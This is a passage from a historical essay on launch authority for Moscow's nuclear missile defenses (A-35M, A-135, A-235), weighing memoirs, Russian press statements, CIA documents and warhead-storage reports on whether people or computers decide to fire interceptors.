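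One of these rules concerned false targets. During state tests, the radar produced a false ballistic target about once every 500 hours, or 17 to 18 times in a year of continuous operation. Votintsev demanded in 1977 that the units "exclude any possibility" of false information. Tyurin thought this unachievable, because a radar has to separate faint echoes from noise. Raising the threshold for accepting an echo reduces false targets but makes the radar miss more real ones, so choosing a threshold meant judging whether a missed warhead or a false one was worse. From June 1978 he led a group that looked for the causes and made false targets more than ten times rarer, which would be fewer than two a year.

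For the newer systems, civilians wrote many of the programs. Moiseenko was responsible for the hardware of Aldan's command and computing center from 1966 until April 1970, just before the June interception. He then joined the new software bureau, which began as an offshoot of the Academy of Sciences' computing center in Novosibirsk. The academy's scientists wanted to study general programming problems. The first officer chosen as director turned the job down when he realized that he would be responsible for the combat software while the scientists set the research agenda. None of the computing center's staff who had moved to the bureau volunteered for Argun, so Moiseenko's department took it on. A group of mostly recent graduates wrote Argun's programs between April 1973 and March 1974.

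### What the crews did, and a simulated attack

Crews still had a lot of work to do in the automated system. Votintsev planned the units around departments of 40 to 60 officers, each with four shifts for combat duty and a maintenance group. When Tyurin arrived at Kubinka, the radar's transmitters ran for barely 10 hours between failures, and a repair could take five days. Damage affected 43 of the site's 101 output stages. The troops asked Votintsev to let them temporarily operate with 7 transmitters per half-sector instead of 11 to 13. Tyurin's engineers eventually increased the time between failures to 60 hours.

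Computers and other components also failed in the early tests at Sary Shagan. In November 1960, a V-1000 came close enough to a warhead to count as an interception, but its fragments did not destroy the target. Ostapenko said that failed components then spoiled another 11 launches before the success of March 1961. Moiseenko remembered exhausting shifts looking for faults in a vacuum-tube computer at the range. That computer processed measurements after each flight and did not steer the interceptor, so its breakdowns delayed the next test without endangering the current one. In these accounts, people intervene by making repairs between launches, and neither man describes an operator taking over from the computer or stopping it once an interceptor was in flight.

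Tyurin describes the closest thing to a manual safeguard in his account of an accident in November 1978. The combat programs were being revised again, and the specialists were using a computer model of the radar that could simulate a mass missile attack from North America. The duty engineer at the corps command post, a Major Alekseev, had to disconnect the output to the data network before anyone ran the model. He forgot to do so, and the main command post of the air defense forces received a report of a mass attack.

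A commission arrived the same day and quickly found the cause. The commander in chief formally reprimanded several officers, among them Rodionov and Tyurin, who felt that he was taking the blame for somebody else's carelessness. Tyurin didn't say how long headquarters believed the report, or whether the A-35M responded to it. No interceptor could have flown, because the launchers held dummies. But a false attack generated by a computer model had been reported to a national command post, apparently without anyone having to confirm it, and the precaution against this depended on one tired or distracted man remembering a switch. People received the report at the command post, but it isn't clear from Tyurin's story whether the missile defense would have waited for them if it had been loaded and in combat mode.

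### Memory and secrecy

These men's firsthand accounts agree on the outline where they can be checked against each other: Aldan in 1970, the first complexes around Moscow in 1971, and the modernized system in 1977. They are less reliable on details. Votintsev put Operation K, the nuclear experiments, in December 1956. Ostapenko, who worked at the range, dated it to 1961 and 1962, and Moiseenko remembered seeing green clouds from high-altitude explosions in the autumn of 1961. The later date is surely right. Votintsev and Troshin also disagree about how Kisunko lost his job. Votintsev, who says he was in the room, recalled that the minister dismissed Kisunko by telephone. Troshin said the call only summoned Kisunko to Moscow, where the minister told him in person.

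Kubarev warned readers about this problem himself. His work was top secret, so he kept no notes, and he expected to have made mistakes.

Tyurin is in some ways the most convincing witness, because he was willing to embarrass himself and his superiors. In 1980, the General Staff was investigating a settlement of country houses that civilians and officials were building near the Kubinka radar. According to Tyurin, Votintsev pressed him to sign a report that exaggerated the radiation there. He refused, but then agreed to test whether welding at the houses could disturb the receivers. He knew that the forest would block interference from the ground, so he had the welder raised on a platform until the radar picked up the interference. He called the experiment a "performance." It is a reason for some caution about test results that a commander badly wanted, although it had nothing to do with launching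 missiles.

Secrecy also limited what people knew in the first place. In a later memoir, *Сбивать ракеты научились…* ("They Learned to Shoot Down Missiles..."), Gavrilin (2018) recalled arriving at Sary Shagan as a trained radar engineer and finding that the other officers dodged his questions about what the radar was for. Someone could work on such equipment for years without learning the rules for firing. Gavrilin came to approve of this secrecy, arguing that an adversary should be as uncertain as possible about Soviet weapons, and he deplored the openness of the 1990s. A memoirist with that view might well describe a computer in detail but omit who had authority over it.

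Gavrilin's earlier book has a different weakness as evidence. He presented it as a partly imaginary round table, combining conversations with living specialists and published remarks by dead ones, so it can repeat older claims without confirming them. In his brief history of the field, he wrote that the early-warning system informs the country's leaders so that they can make decisions. His account of the missile defense, a few pages earlier, mentions no such decision, but it only summarizes how the systems developed, and he may have had no occasion to bring it up.

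Votintsev mentioned in passing that soon after he took command in 1967, he and G. P. Skorikov, a general on the air defense staff, agreed on how to draw up a concept for using the new troops in combat and on the requirements for combat duty. Rules on who could order a launch would belong in such documents, but Votintsev never described their contents.

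## What Russian officers and military writers say about the A-135

The veterans of the A-35 did not discuss launch authority in their memoirs. A few short public statements address it for the A-135, and two of them seem to conflict. Mikhail Khodarenok said in 2017 that the system authorizes its own launches, but according to a summary of a 2023 survey of Russian writing, operators press a button. Each statement is one sentence long and reached English readers secondhand, so its interpretation depends heavily on who relayed it and which words they chose.

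### "Completely autonomous"

Sputnik (2017) published Khodarenok's remark on 30 March, the fiftieth anniversary of the Soviet missile and space defense troops. He called the A-135 "completely autonomous" and said this included "target acquisition, locking, authorization of the interceptor launch and its aiming." Taken literally, this means no officer approves a launch.

Khodarenok presumably spoke in Russian, so a translator probably chose these words. "Autonomous" may translate *avtonomnyi*, which Russians also use for self-contained equipment, such as a generator that works without the power grid. In that case he could have meant that the A-135's crew and computers can launch without authorization from outside the system, which would make his remark as much about pre-delegation as about automation.

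"Authorization" is equally ambiguous. On Soviet-designed fighters such as the MiG-29, the letters ПР, for "launch permitted," appear in the pilot's sight when a missile has locked on and the target is in range, but the pilot still has to pull the trigger. Khodarenok's list follows the order of a firing sequence: the radar finds the target and locks on, something permits the launch, and the interceptor flies to the target. (The Russian word *navedenie* covers both aiming a weapon and guiding it in flight.) "Authorization" in this list could easily mean a technical check by the computer, in which case the sentence wouldn't show whether a person also has to agree.

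His chapter in Arbatov and Dvorkin's book, published four years earlier, is clearer. He wrote there that in wartime the crew is locked out and every switch is blocked, so he evidently believed that nobody approves individual shots. But the interview doesn't independently confirm the chapter, because both come from the same man.

Khodarenok had at least some contact with the people who test these missiles. Altair's *Rosja modernizuje A-135 Amur* (2012), a report in the Polish defense press, credits him with a photograph of a 53T6 launch at Sary Shagan on 26 October 2010. He also acknowledged the system's limits, telling Sputnik that no missile defense could fully stop a massive nuclear strike and that an enemy could find out where the silos were. He said that information about the A-135's successor was classified, but he didn't explain how he knew about launch authorization, which one would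 expect to be at least as secret.

The rest of the article is less careful than his remarks. It gives the A-35 a coverage of 400 square kilometers, less than half the area of Moscow at the time, and puts it on combat alert in September 1971, when a commission was still testing its first complexes. GlobalSecurity, an American military reference site, has since repeated Khodarenok's comments about new computers almost word for word in *A-135 / ABM-3*, as fact and without quotation marks. The two sites therefore provide only one witness for the claim.

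### Who turns on combat mode

In the same article's example of an attack, Russia's leaders are considering a counterstrike when "the combat mode is activated on the A-135." Sputnik didn't say who activates it. Combat mode comes on before the Don-2N has found anything, so the decision has to rest on data from the early-warning network. It also comes on while the leaders are still considering retaliation, so activation apparently doesn't depend on their ordering a counterstrike. The leaders could still activate it in a separate decision, but so could an officer at the missile defense division under standing instructions, someone at the early-warning center, or a signal that needs nobody's consent.

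Major General Grabchuk's remark that the defense "begins its combat cycle" when it receives target data doesn't establish that engagement is automatic, though it sounds that way. Commanders often talk about units and equipment like this. An artillery general may say that a battery opened fire even though an officer gave the order. In DefenceTalk's report of the interview, Grabchuk doesn't mention anyone authorizing any part of the cycle.

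There is better evidence of human judgment one step earlier, in the early-warning network. Oleg Shakirov's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), a survey for the London think tank European Leadership Network, quotes a Russian account of a North Korean missile launch in March 2022. According to this account, the radars and command posts established that they had detected a launch, but the staff analyzed the missile's flight and made the final decision on whether the launch was valid. An anonymous study note on the paper, posted on the student website Knowt, identifies the speaker as Sergei Suchkov, head of Russia's main center for missile attack warning.

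If the same rule applies when a missile is heading for Moscow, at least one person makes a judgment before the A-135 receives a target. Whether it applies is very uncertain, because the North Korean launch didn't threaten Moscow and the staff could take their time. Confirming that a missile is real is also a separate step from ordering a nuclear-armed defense into combat mode, although engineers could have linked the two so that the first leads directly to the second. In that case, an officer at the warning center might start the A-135's battle without thinking of the confirmation as a launch decision.

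According to the note on Knowt, Yury Anoshko, director general of the company Radio Technical and Information Systems, insists that people must make the decisions based on early-warning data, because a software error could have irreversible consequences. He cited the film *Terminator* as a warning. This is an opinion about how such systems should work, not a description of how the A-135 works.

### The button

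Shakirov also writes in the study note that the Don-2N can track more than 100 complex ballistic targets automatically, but that human operators must still "press the button" to launch interceptors. He doesn't attribute this to anyone and gives no date or Russian wording. He drew his material on early warning and nuclear command mainly from Russian military journals and supplemented it with remarks by practitioners and policymakers, so the phrase could come from an engineer's article or an officer's interview. The two would deserve different weight, because an engineer might be describing a control panel, while an officer might be describing the rules for using it.

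The note agrees with the passage in Shakirov's paper about the North Korean launch, which is some reason to trust the note. It is less precise about the Don-2N. Missilery.info's figure of 100 is for single ballistic targets, not for whole clouds of warheads and decoys. Somebody between the original speaker and the note probably confused the cloud with the objects in it, and the same person could have reduced a complicated procedure to a button.

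Sputnik's *Which Russian Weapons Systems Have Built-In AI?* (14 June 2023) gives some support to the claim about the button. According to the article, the Don-2N "automatically detects targets and offers a course of action for operators," and interceptors fly "if an intercept decision is made." The article names no source and doesn't identify who makes the decision. It also credits the interceptors with finding targets and recognizing decoys, which the radar and computers on the ground do.

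The Russian Defense Ministry's weekly, *Zvezda*, had published a very similar description of the radar in 2022, including the options for action. Sputnik may have paraphrased it. If so, the claim that the Don-2N presents options has one source instead of two, though a more official one than Sputnik's article suggests.

The occasion may have influenced what the writers emphasized. An anniversary article in 2017 was a natural place to praise automation. By 2023, people were arguing about autonomous weapons, and Russia had told a United Nations expert group in 2022 that losing meaningful human control over them would be unacceptable, so a Russian writer had more reason to mention the operators. None of the people quoted here reported a change in the A-135's procedures between 2017 and 2023.

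| Speaker or writer | Date | Wording | Decision it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodarenok, in Sputnik | 30 March 2017 | Autonomous, including "authorization of the interceptor launch" | Firing at a target |
| Staff writers, Sputnik | 30 March 2017 | "the combat mode is activated" | Switch to combat mode |
| Grabchuk, in DefenceTalk | Undated | "begins its combat cycle" | Switch to combat mode |
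| Suchkov, quoted by Shakirov | 2022 or 2023 | Personnel made "the final decision on the validity of the launch" | Confirming an early warning |
| Unnamed, in the note on Knowt | Undated | Operators must "press the button" | Launch, or permission for the system to launch |
| Staff writers, Sputnik | 14 June 2023 | "if an intercept decision is made" | Firing at one target or at a whole attack |

### Whether the accounts conflict

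Khodarenok and the unnamed source of the button remark contradict each other only if both were talking about the launch of an interceptor at a particular target in wartime. If they were, one of them is wrong, and it isn't obvious which. Khodarenok is a named expert who wrote about the subject at length, but the button remark fits the description of operators who receive options from the radar.

They may instead have had different modes in mind. The 2023 article on AI includes a similar case, the Russian S-350 air defense missile system. An informed source had told Sputnik that an S-350 shot down several Ukrainian aircraft and drones in fully automatic mode. But according to the same article, the system's operators have the last word and can either approve the computer's plan or enter a different one. Both accounts can be true if the crew can choose how much to leave to the machine. If it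 can't, "fully automatic" mode may still leave the final decision to the operators.

The A-135 might offer a similar choice. In Khodarenok's chapter, the switches are blocked only in wartime, so the system may use a slower procedure at other times, perhaps for a single missile launched by accident. Test crews firing a 53T6 at Sary Shagan presumably also need somebody's permission, and an engineer who had watched them might remember a button. But neither Khodarenok nor Grabchuk mentions a second launch mode for the A-135, so this explanation is based on analogy.

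Another possibility, which fits the evidence best, is that the button enables the system and the machine then does the firing. In Khodarenok's chapter, somebody can place the defense in its combat cycle, and people lose control only after that. In Sputnik's sequence from 2017, combat mode is activated in a separate step, before the Don-2N finds the warheads. The time available also supports this reading, since it is enough for one press of a button but hardly for ten. Khodarenok's list of autonomous functions begins with target acquisition, so it doesn't cover what switches the system on.

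Two details suggest instead that the decision is made during the attack, not hours ahead of it. The button in the study note is for launching interceptors, and the operators in Sputnik's 2023 article are reacting to something the radar has already detected. Perhaps the computer works out a plan for the whole attack, an operator accepts it, and the program then fires at one target after another. The operator would have seen real tracks on the screen before agreeing, which is more than an enabling decision requires, but would still be making a single decision about the entire cloud without judging any object in it separately.

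So a person most likely switches the A-135 to combat mode or accepts a plan, and the computers handle the individual launches. This conclusion is tentative because it depends heavily on one man's chapter and on a phrase whose author is unknown. For the A-135 to start a battle with no human decision during the attack, the warning network would have to switch it to combat mode automatically, without anyone confirming the warning. Grabchuk's wording allows for this. Suchkov's account is evidence against it, but only if his staff would follow the same procedure with a missile 15 minutes from Moscow. Even then, people would have had to attach the warheads and grant nuclear release beforehand.

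The original Russian of the button remark would help clarify the operator's role, especially if it showed whether the operator presses the button before or after the computer picks its targets. The button would be an enabling switch if pressed before, but would give the operator some say over what the system fires at if pressed after.

### New computers, newer missiles and the A-235

Khodarenok told Sputnik that engineers had modernized the A-135 several times, above all its computers, and that it now ran much faster. Faster computers need less time to calculate a warhead's path, but speed alone doesn't show whether the designers gave the seconds saved to an operator or used them to observe the decoys for longer before firing. New software could have changed who has to approve a launch, but Khodarenok mentioned no such change.

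In 2012, Altair reported a Russian plan to put unused silos around Moscow back into service as part of a large modernization. Filling more silos would give the computers more interceptors to coordinate and make it even less practical for people to approve each launch. A 2017 test showed that the newer short-range missile, the PRS-1M, works, but the rules for launching it at a test range may differ from those around Moscow.

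A higher ceiling would not necessarily help an operator either. Sputnik gives the 53T6's maximum altitude as 45 kilometers, while Missilery.info lists 30. Intercepting higher keeps the nuclear explosion farther from the ground but leaves less time for tracking and deciding. If the computer starts sorting warheads from decoys at 100 kilometers, moving the interception from 30 kilometers to 45 cuts that time from about 16 seconds to 10 or less.

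Senior officers have expected the A-135 to last a long time. One Aerospace Forces commander said in a radio interview that it would stay ahead of new threats for the next few decades, according to Sputnik's *Moscow’s Missile Shield Will Last for Decades to Come* (2015). The A-135's planned successor is the A-235, often called Nudol after its interceptor. Published accounts differ on whether the A-235 is already in service.

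On 20 June 2026 the Russian site InoSMI published a translation of a Military Watch Magazine article, which reported that the A-235 had been on duty since 2019 and had replaced parts of the A-135. Ten days earlier, RBC-Ukraine's *Moscow still relies on Soviet-era missile defense system, media report* (2026) had described the A-235 as a project that began in 1986 and was still in development, with test launches of the Nudol since 2014. RBC-Ukraine relied on Defense Express, a Ukrainian outlet with little reason to praise Russian weapons. But in June 2023, four years after the A-235 supposedly went on duty, Sputnik also described it as undergoing testing, and a Russian state agency is unlikely to play down a finished system. The complete A-235 is therefore probably not in service. Some of its parts may be, since RBC-Ukraine also reports that newer components are gradually replacing old ones.

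Military Watch Magazine describes "automated" battle management and almost instant decision-making but does not identify who or what decides. InoSMI's Russian translation of the article uses *avtomatizirovannyi*, the Russian word that implies a crew. Since the translators were rendering an English word, their choice is not evidence of how Russian engineers classify the system.

The type of warhead could matter more than the computers. According to the magazine, the A-235's interceptors destroy their targets by colliding with them. An interceptor without a nuclear charge would need neither nuclear release nor warhead mating, which would remove two of the human decisions required before an A-135 launch, even if the firing program stayed the same. Leaders might also be much more willing to leave it in combat mode all the time. But the same article also says the interceptors explode near their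 targets, so its author may not have known what they carry. RBC-Ukraine still reports that the A-135's own missiles have nuclear warheads.

It is uncertain whether the Nudol is mainly meant to stop missiles or to destroy satellites, and *Aerostat*, by Bart Hendrickx, describes a long debate over the question. If it is primarily an anti-satellite weapon, its launch rules could be quite different from those of the A-135, because commanders can usually predict a satellite's path days in advance and would have plenty of time to ask the leadership for permission. Hendrickx also found documents on another long-range interceptor project, Aerostat, for which the Defense Ministry chose Almaz-Antey as prime contractor on 12 July 2013.

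## What archives, foreign intelligence and warhead storage show

A secret manual that the General Staff issued in 1963 contains the clearest written rule on who could fire a Soviet nuclear defensive missile. The rule left the decision to generals in the field. But the manual was written mainly with aircraft in mind, and the A-35 was still under construction. Later documents deal more directly with the Moscow system but contain less about authority. How the troops stored their warheads is better evidence that a person had to act before a nuclear interception.

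### The General Staff's manual

The *General Staff Operations Manual* (CIA, 1978) covers the forces that defended the Soviet Union against aircraft, missiles and spacecraft. These forces consisted of air defense districts and armies, which contained corps and divisions. The CIA obtained the manual and sent a translation to a short list of senior officials in February 1978.

Under paragraph 139, commanders of districts, armies, corps and divisions could decide to use missiles with nuclear warheads. The missiles were to be used against large groups of attackers, or in some cases against single aircraft breaking through to the most important sites. So the General Staff was willing to let a division commander make a nuclear decision in air defense, but it kept strategic strikes under central control. The Strategic Rocket Forces were to strike according to plans of the Supreme High Command, the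 wartime leadership of the armed forces.

This looks like pre-delegation, but the paragraph may describe only the last step. The manual is mainly about a nuclear war that has already begun, so the leadership could have granted nuclear release to the whole force at the start and left commanders to choose where to use the weapons. The manual also required forces on alert to go into battle immediately if the enemy attacked by surprise. That suggests pre-delegation, because there would have been little time to wait for permission, but the forces could have started with conventional missiles.

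The district commander also had to decide beforehand how to allocate the nuclear missiles and the procedure for using them. The higher command approved the district's air defense plan, so Moscow presumably knew the procedure in peacetime, but this approval didn't necessarily give anyone permission to carry out the plan.

Paragraph 139 probably did not cover interceptors like those of the A-35. Another paragraph lists the targets for nuclear surface-to-air missiles, which are cruise missiles and several kinds of aircraft, but not ballistic missiles. Paragraph 135 deals with ballistic missiles in a single sentence, which assigns them to the antimissile forces without naming anyone who decides. But the surface-to-air missile troops also had the job of destroying ballistic missiles, so an officer could have argued that paragraph 139 applied to interceptors too. The question probably never came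 up in 1963, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear interceptors in service around Moscow then.

If officers later carried the rule over to the A-35M, it would have let Rodionov, as commander of the missile defense corps, decide. But the chain of command had changed by then. Votintsev recalled in Поздеев that when he took over in 1967, the directorate building the system still belonged to the Moscow air defense district. He agreed with the air defense staff that the corps would be separate and report directly to him. The new troops were also to get their own combat-use concept, which may have replaced the manual on this point.

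According to the manual, computers would lighten the work of commanders and staff officers. A district command post was to make wide use of automation, but also to prepare the data that the commander needed for a decision. In 1963, then, the General Staff expected a general to make decisions with a machine's help. This is weak evidence about the A-35, because a general had much longer to follow a bomber raid than a missile attack, so the designers of a missile defense had more reason to let the computer continue alone.

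### American intelligence

In October 1982 the US intelligence agencies completed a joint assessment, the CIA's *Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense* (1982). Its key judgments and its description of the Moscow system do not cover who could order a launch. The president's national security adviser had requested the assessment to answer four other questions: what the Soviet programs aimed to do, how well the equipment performed, what potential the Soviet Union had to build defenses beyond the treaty limits, and how likely it was to do so.

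This isn't surprising, because American planners wanted to know whether warheads would get through, and which Soviet officer pressed a button hardly mattered for that. Censors also removed passages before releasing the estimate, so the agencies may have known more than the public text contains. The second volume, which the agencies wrote for staff planners, would be a more likely place to look.

The analysts concluded that the existing defenses could probably counter a small attack without decoys or chaff, but that a larger number of warheads would quickly use up the interceptors. They had not analyzed how the Soviet systems would handle several engagements at once, and they said the complexity and severe time limits of missile defense made any prediction very uncertain. The estimate has no detailed model of such a battle, which would have needed an assumption about how quickly the crew acted,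 or whether it acted at all.

The CIA estimate helps clarify the word "autonomously", which was hard to interpret in Khodarenok's interview. It describes a missile defense site as operating "autonomously" when its radar works without tracking data from a more distant one. CIA analysts thought that a single Flat Twin, a new Soviet radar, would be practically useless against long-range missiles if it worked alone. The Defense Intelligence Agency and Army intelligence thought it could protect a useful sector. This dispute was about radar coverage, not about whether a crew approved the shots.

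Khodarenok may have meant "completely autonomous" in a similar sense, although this wouldn't explain why he included launch authorization.

### The rules for offensive missiles

Far more is public about how Soviet leaders would have ordered a nuclear strike. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 handbook that Podvig edited, describes a procedure with several safeguards. First, the national leader, acting as supreme commander, had to issue a "preliminary command," which connected the links of the command network so that they could carry a launch order. The early-warning system then had to produce a "missile attack" signal, normally after radars had confirmed what the satellites saw. Only then could the leader order a launch. The General Staff would send the order to missile launchers, submarines and bombers, with codes that proved it was genuine and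 released the weapons.

A first strike required an extra step because there would be no attack for the warning system to detect. The supreme commander and the defense minister would have had to order the central command post to generate the signal by hand, which prevented the leader from starting a nuclear war alone.

Interceptors are not among the weapons that receive the order in this account, and the offensive procedure fits missile defense badly. If interceptors had needed the same launch order, the leader would have had to decide on retaliation before anyone could defend Moscow, and the warheads might have arrived first. Sputnik's account of an attack also suggests a separate rule, since the A-135 goes into combat mode while the leaders are still considering a counterstrike. One could argue that the same rules must have applied to interceptors, since they carried nuclear charges, some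 very powerful, and leaders who took such care over their offensive weapons would hardly have neglected these.

A separate rule for missile defense could still have involved the leadership. For example, the preliminary command might have authorized interceptor launches while offensive missiles still required a further order. This would have saved time without letting a corps commander begin using nuclear weapons. This is only a possibility, because the chapter doesn't connect the preliminary command with interceptors.

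The warning signal went to the General Staff and the central command post of the Air Defense Forces. The missile defense troops belonged to the Air Defense Forces, so their superiors would have learned of an attack without waiting for the leadership to react. According to the chapter, officers at the two posts would probably have had to confirm a satellite warning. But if the number of detected launches passed a certain minimum, the warning might have gone to the highest levels automatically, and duty officers would have assessed its credibility afterwards.

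This weakens the evidence from Suchkov's account of the North Korean launch, in which people decided whether the warning was valid. They could do that for one missile, but the warning of a large attack might have followed a faster route. However, the automatic message described in the chapter only informed leaders and did not launch anything.

In a surprise attack, the signal would also have helped switch the command network for offensive forces from regular duty to "combat mode." The chapter uses that phrase to describe the network, not the A-135. The same event could have switched on both, but the shared wording doesn't prove that it did.

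According to the chapter, Soviet planners rejected an early, automatic version of Perimeter, a backup system for ordering retaliation. Perimeter used command rockets, which would fly over the missile fields and transmit the launch order by radio. In the early version, these rockets would have launched automatically if someone had activated the system in a crisis and nobody stopped it within a certain time. Planners feared that nobody would be able to stop it. By all indications, the deployed system needs a human order. But once a command rocket is transmitting, missiles in silos can launch without any action by their crews.

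So Soviet planners refused to let a machine decide to retaliate but let one carry out the decision after a person had made it. The A-135 would follow the same pattern if an officer switches on combat mode and the computer then fires at the targets. The comparison makes this reading more plausible but can't show that missile defense officers followed the same principle. They might have accepted a greater risk of firing by mistake, since a missile fired at an incoming warhead doesn't destroy a foreign city.

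The evidence for all of this is thin. A note to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* says that there is almost no information about the Russian command system. The paper's description relies mainly on a 1995 book by the American specialist Bruce Blair, with some material from Valery Yarynich and Steven Zaloga.

### A memo from the Katayev archive

Vitaly Katayev worked on the defense industry for the Communist Party's Central Committee and kept many papers from the job. One of them, a 1985 memo, summarizes what each version of the Moscow defense could do or was supposed to do. The most sensitive words and numbers are written in by hand, which was normal in secret Soviet documents.

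| System | Ballistic missiles it could stop | Pershing II-type missiles it could stop | Status in the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-35M | One, from some directions | Up to 6 | On combat duty since 1979 |
| A-135 | 1–2 modern or future intercontinental missiles | Up to 35 | Due for completion in 1987 |
| A-235 | 8–12 complex ballistic targets | Up to 40 | Due for tests in 1995 |

The wording does not specify what counts as one missile. It probably means a single warhead with its decoys, since a missile with ten warheads would have been a much harder target. Expectations were modest either way. The A-35M could have stopped six of the 108 Pershing II missiles planned for West Germany. In 2017, Podvig repeated the estimate of one or two intercontinental missiles for the A-135, adding that it assumed a full set of interceptors. The system no longer has its long-range interceptors.

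The A-135 design included 100 interceptors. If stopping the largest attack it could handle took all of them, it would have used 50 on each of two intercontinental missiles, but fewer than three on each of 35 Pershing IIs. The memo doesn't give these ratios, and the radar or computers could have set the limit instead of the number of interceptors. Still, such a large difference suggests that the designers expected decoys to draw many of the interceptors. If so, an officer who switched on combat mode against just two missiles might have been permitting dozens of nuclear explosions over the Moscow region.

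The memo does not cover who had that power, what the crew did during a battle or where the warheads were. Katayev's colleagues dealt with the defense industry and needed to know what the designers had promised and when they would deliver it. A secret memo can be wrong even on these matters, and this one puts the A-35M on combat duty in 1979, a year later than Tyurin's better-supported date.

### Dummies on the launchers

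Votintsev said in Поздеев that armed interceptors could not stand ready around Moscow because an accident or sabotage could have contaminated a densely populated area. The A-35's launchers were above ground and in the open, and its missiles carried corrosive liquid propellants and a powerful nuclear charge. He called keeping armed missiles there permanently "simply inadmissible."

This is why the troops armed the A-35M's missiles only at a technical base and kept dummies on the launchers. Votintsev called them "electrical and weight" dummies, so they presumably matched the real missiles in weight and electrical connections and let crews test the launchers and practice. The computers could be running and the crews on watch without any missile able to fly. Even if the A-35M was fully automated and on round-the-clock combat duty, as claimed, that does not mean a computer could have started a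 nuclear battle on an ordinary day.

Votintsev added that by 1977 his troops had greatly shortened the time needed to prepare the interceptors and bring them to the launchers in a crisis, but he gave no figure. His account is still strong evidence, because he commanded these troops and was describing an arrangement that made his own system look less ready.

The published description of the Moscow system in the CIA estimate mentions operational launchers but doesn't mention that any held dummies instead of missiles. American analysts may not have known about the dummies, or censors may have removed a passage about them.

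### The warheads of the A-135

The evidence for the A-135 is weaker. Podvig wrote in 2017 that its interceptors reportedly do not carry nuclear warheads in normal times, citing a 2011 article by Alexander Stukalin in *Moscow Defense Brief*. Podvig did not confirm the report himself. If the report is right, he wrote, crews would install the warheads during a "threatening period." He inferred that the warheads would normally be kept at Borovsk-1, a storage site about 80 kilometers southwest of Moscow.

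The A-35's practice makes the report more believable, though not all of Votintsev's reasons apply to the A-135. Its missiles are in silos, which protect them better than open launchers, and the short-range ones burn solid fuel. But some of the silos are in Moscow's outer suburbs, where an accident with a nuclear charge would still be dangerous.

Podvig thought that storing the warheads separately showed little confidence in the system, because it would make the system far less useful in a surprise attack. Votintsev said the A-35M's warheads were stored separately for safety. The two reasons support each other, because a defense that can stop only one or two missiles does little to justify the risk of keeping dozens of nuclear charges beside a large city. The radars are useful even without warheads, since Russia also uses them for early warning and tracking objects in space.

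Satellite images have shown 68 short-range interceptor positions at five sites: 16 each at Lytkarino and Skhodnya, and 12 each at Sofrino, Korolev and Vnukovo. At one warhead per missile, the system needs 68 warheads. This number is sometimes useful for estimating the size of the Russian arsenal, but it is based on a count of launchers. A photograph of a closed silo can't show whether the missile inside has its warhead, or whether Russia still has a usable warhead for every missile.

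Articles that describe the A-135 as nuclear-armed don't show whether warheads are fitted to the missiles either. RBC-Ukraine reported in 2026 that the interceptors had nuclear warheads, but it could have meant the type of weapon the missiles would carry in war. Evidence of fitted warheads would have to be more specific, such as an account by someone who served at a launch site, or signs that special convoys visited all five sites in a crisis.

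Moving the warheads would take hours. At an assumed average of 40 kilometers an hour, a convoy would need two hours to cover 80 kilometers, and Sofrino is on the far side of Moscow from Borovsk. Crews at each site would then have to arm 12 or 16 missiles. An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, so nobody could start this work after the warning and finish it in time.

Stukalin's and Podvig's reports predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Normal practice may have changed since then, or the leadership may have ordered crews to fit some warheads without announcing it.

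### What separate storage can prove

If the warheads are in a depot, a computer error at the radar or command center cannot cause a nuclear interception until someone orders crews to fit them to the interceptors. That order is the best-documented human decision in the A-35M's engagement sequence. The A-135 probably requires one too, if the reports are accurate and still apply.

A dummy on an A-35M launcher could not take off, but an A-135 silo without a warhead may still contain a real missile. Storing the warhead elsewhere would prevent a nuclear explosion, but would not by itself prevent a mistaken launch.

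The protection from keeping warheads in storage also disappears when war seems likely. Leaders who feared an attack would order the warheads mated to the interceptors, which might then remain armed in their silos for days or weeks. If the system were also in combat mode during that time and needed no further permission, a false target could set off the engagement sequence without anyone choosing to fire at it.

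Fitting the interceptors with warheads doesn't necessarily allow the computer to use them. Russia's land-based strategic missiles stand on alert with their warheads attached, but their crews still need an order and codes from above. The interceptors could have a similar lock. A crisis order might have let crews install the warheads while the leadership kept the authority to use them, or it might have given both permissions together. Votintsev and Podvig don't discuss such a lock.

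Separate storage of the warheads fits two opposite explanations. Soviet and Russian leaders may have wanted firm human control throughout. Alternatively, engineers who knew that the launchers would hold no nuclear charges in peacetime may have seen less need for a person to approve each shot in war, which would have made a fully automatic battle program easier to accept. The storage arrangement alone can't show which explanation is correct.

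### The records that would settle it

The most useful document would be the standing instructions for the duty crew at the main command center. They should identify who could switch on combat mode, whether that person needed a code or a telephone call, and what the crew had to do when the computer proposed targets. In 1967, Votintsev and Skorikov planned a concept for the combat use of the A-35M. If officers completed it, it could show whether the air defense leadership kept the old manual's rule for corps commanders. Versions from the 1970s would matter most, since the first interceptors around Moscow were not ready before then.

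The report of the 1977 state commission might describe the operators' tasks, and the decree that accepted the A-35M that December could have had a secret annex on its use. Troshin gives the decree's number, 1134-368, so a historian with access to the archives could request it by number. The rules for handing over warheads would show whether the order to fit them also released them for use or whether the leadership had to send a second order.

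Technical drawings would be less conclusive than logs from realistic exercises, which could show what the crews actually did. The drawings might show a launch-approval switch that crews had orders to leave on, or a veto button that nobody had time to use. If an operator had to confirm every simulated launch, the log should contain a separate entry for each confirmation. If it contained only one entry, for switching on combat mode, followed by dozens of launches, Khodarenok's description would be hard to dispute.

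## How the United States handled launch authority for its own nuclear interceptors

The United States also built a nuclear missile defense, called Safeguard, and had to fit a president's decision into the same few minutes. In the 1980s Congress debated the harder question of whether computers could open fire on missiles still climbing from their launch sites, then passed a law requiring a human decision. That law's scope is easier to establish than who could have fired Safeguard.

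### Safeguard

Safeguard had two nuclear interceptors. Spartan, with a charge of about five megatons, was meant to destroy warheads above the atmosphere. Sprint, which was much smaller and reached its target within about 15 seconds, was meant to catch those that got through. In early 1972 the U.S. Department of Defense asked for authority to deploy the system at four fields of Minuteman missiles, citing technical progress, a growing Soviet threat and the lack of an arms agreement. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty followed in May, and the Army finished only one site, near Nekoma in North Dakota, with 30 Spartans and 70 Sprints. The A-135 had nearly the same split among its 100 interceptors. Nekoma became fully operational on 1 October 1975. The House of Representatives voted the next day to close it, and the Army shut the interceptors down early in 1976.

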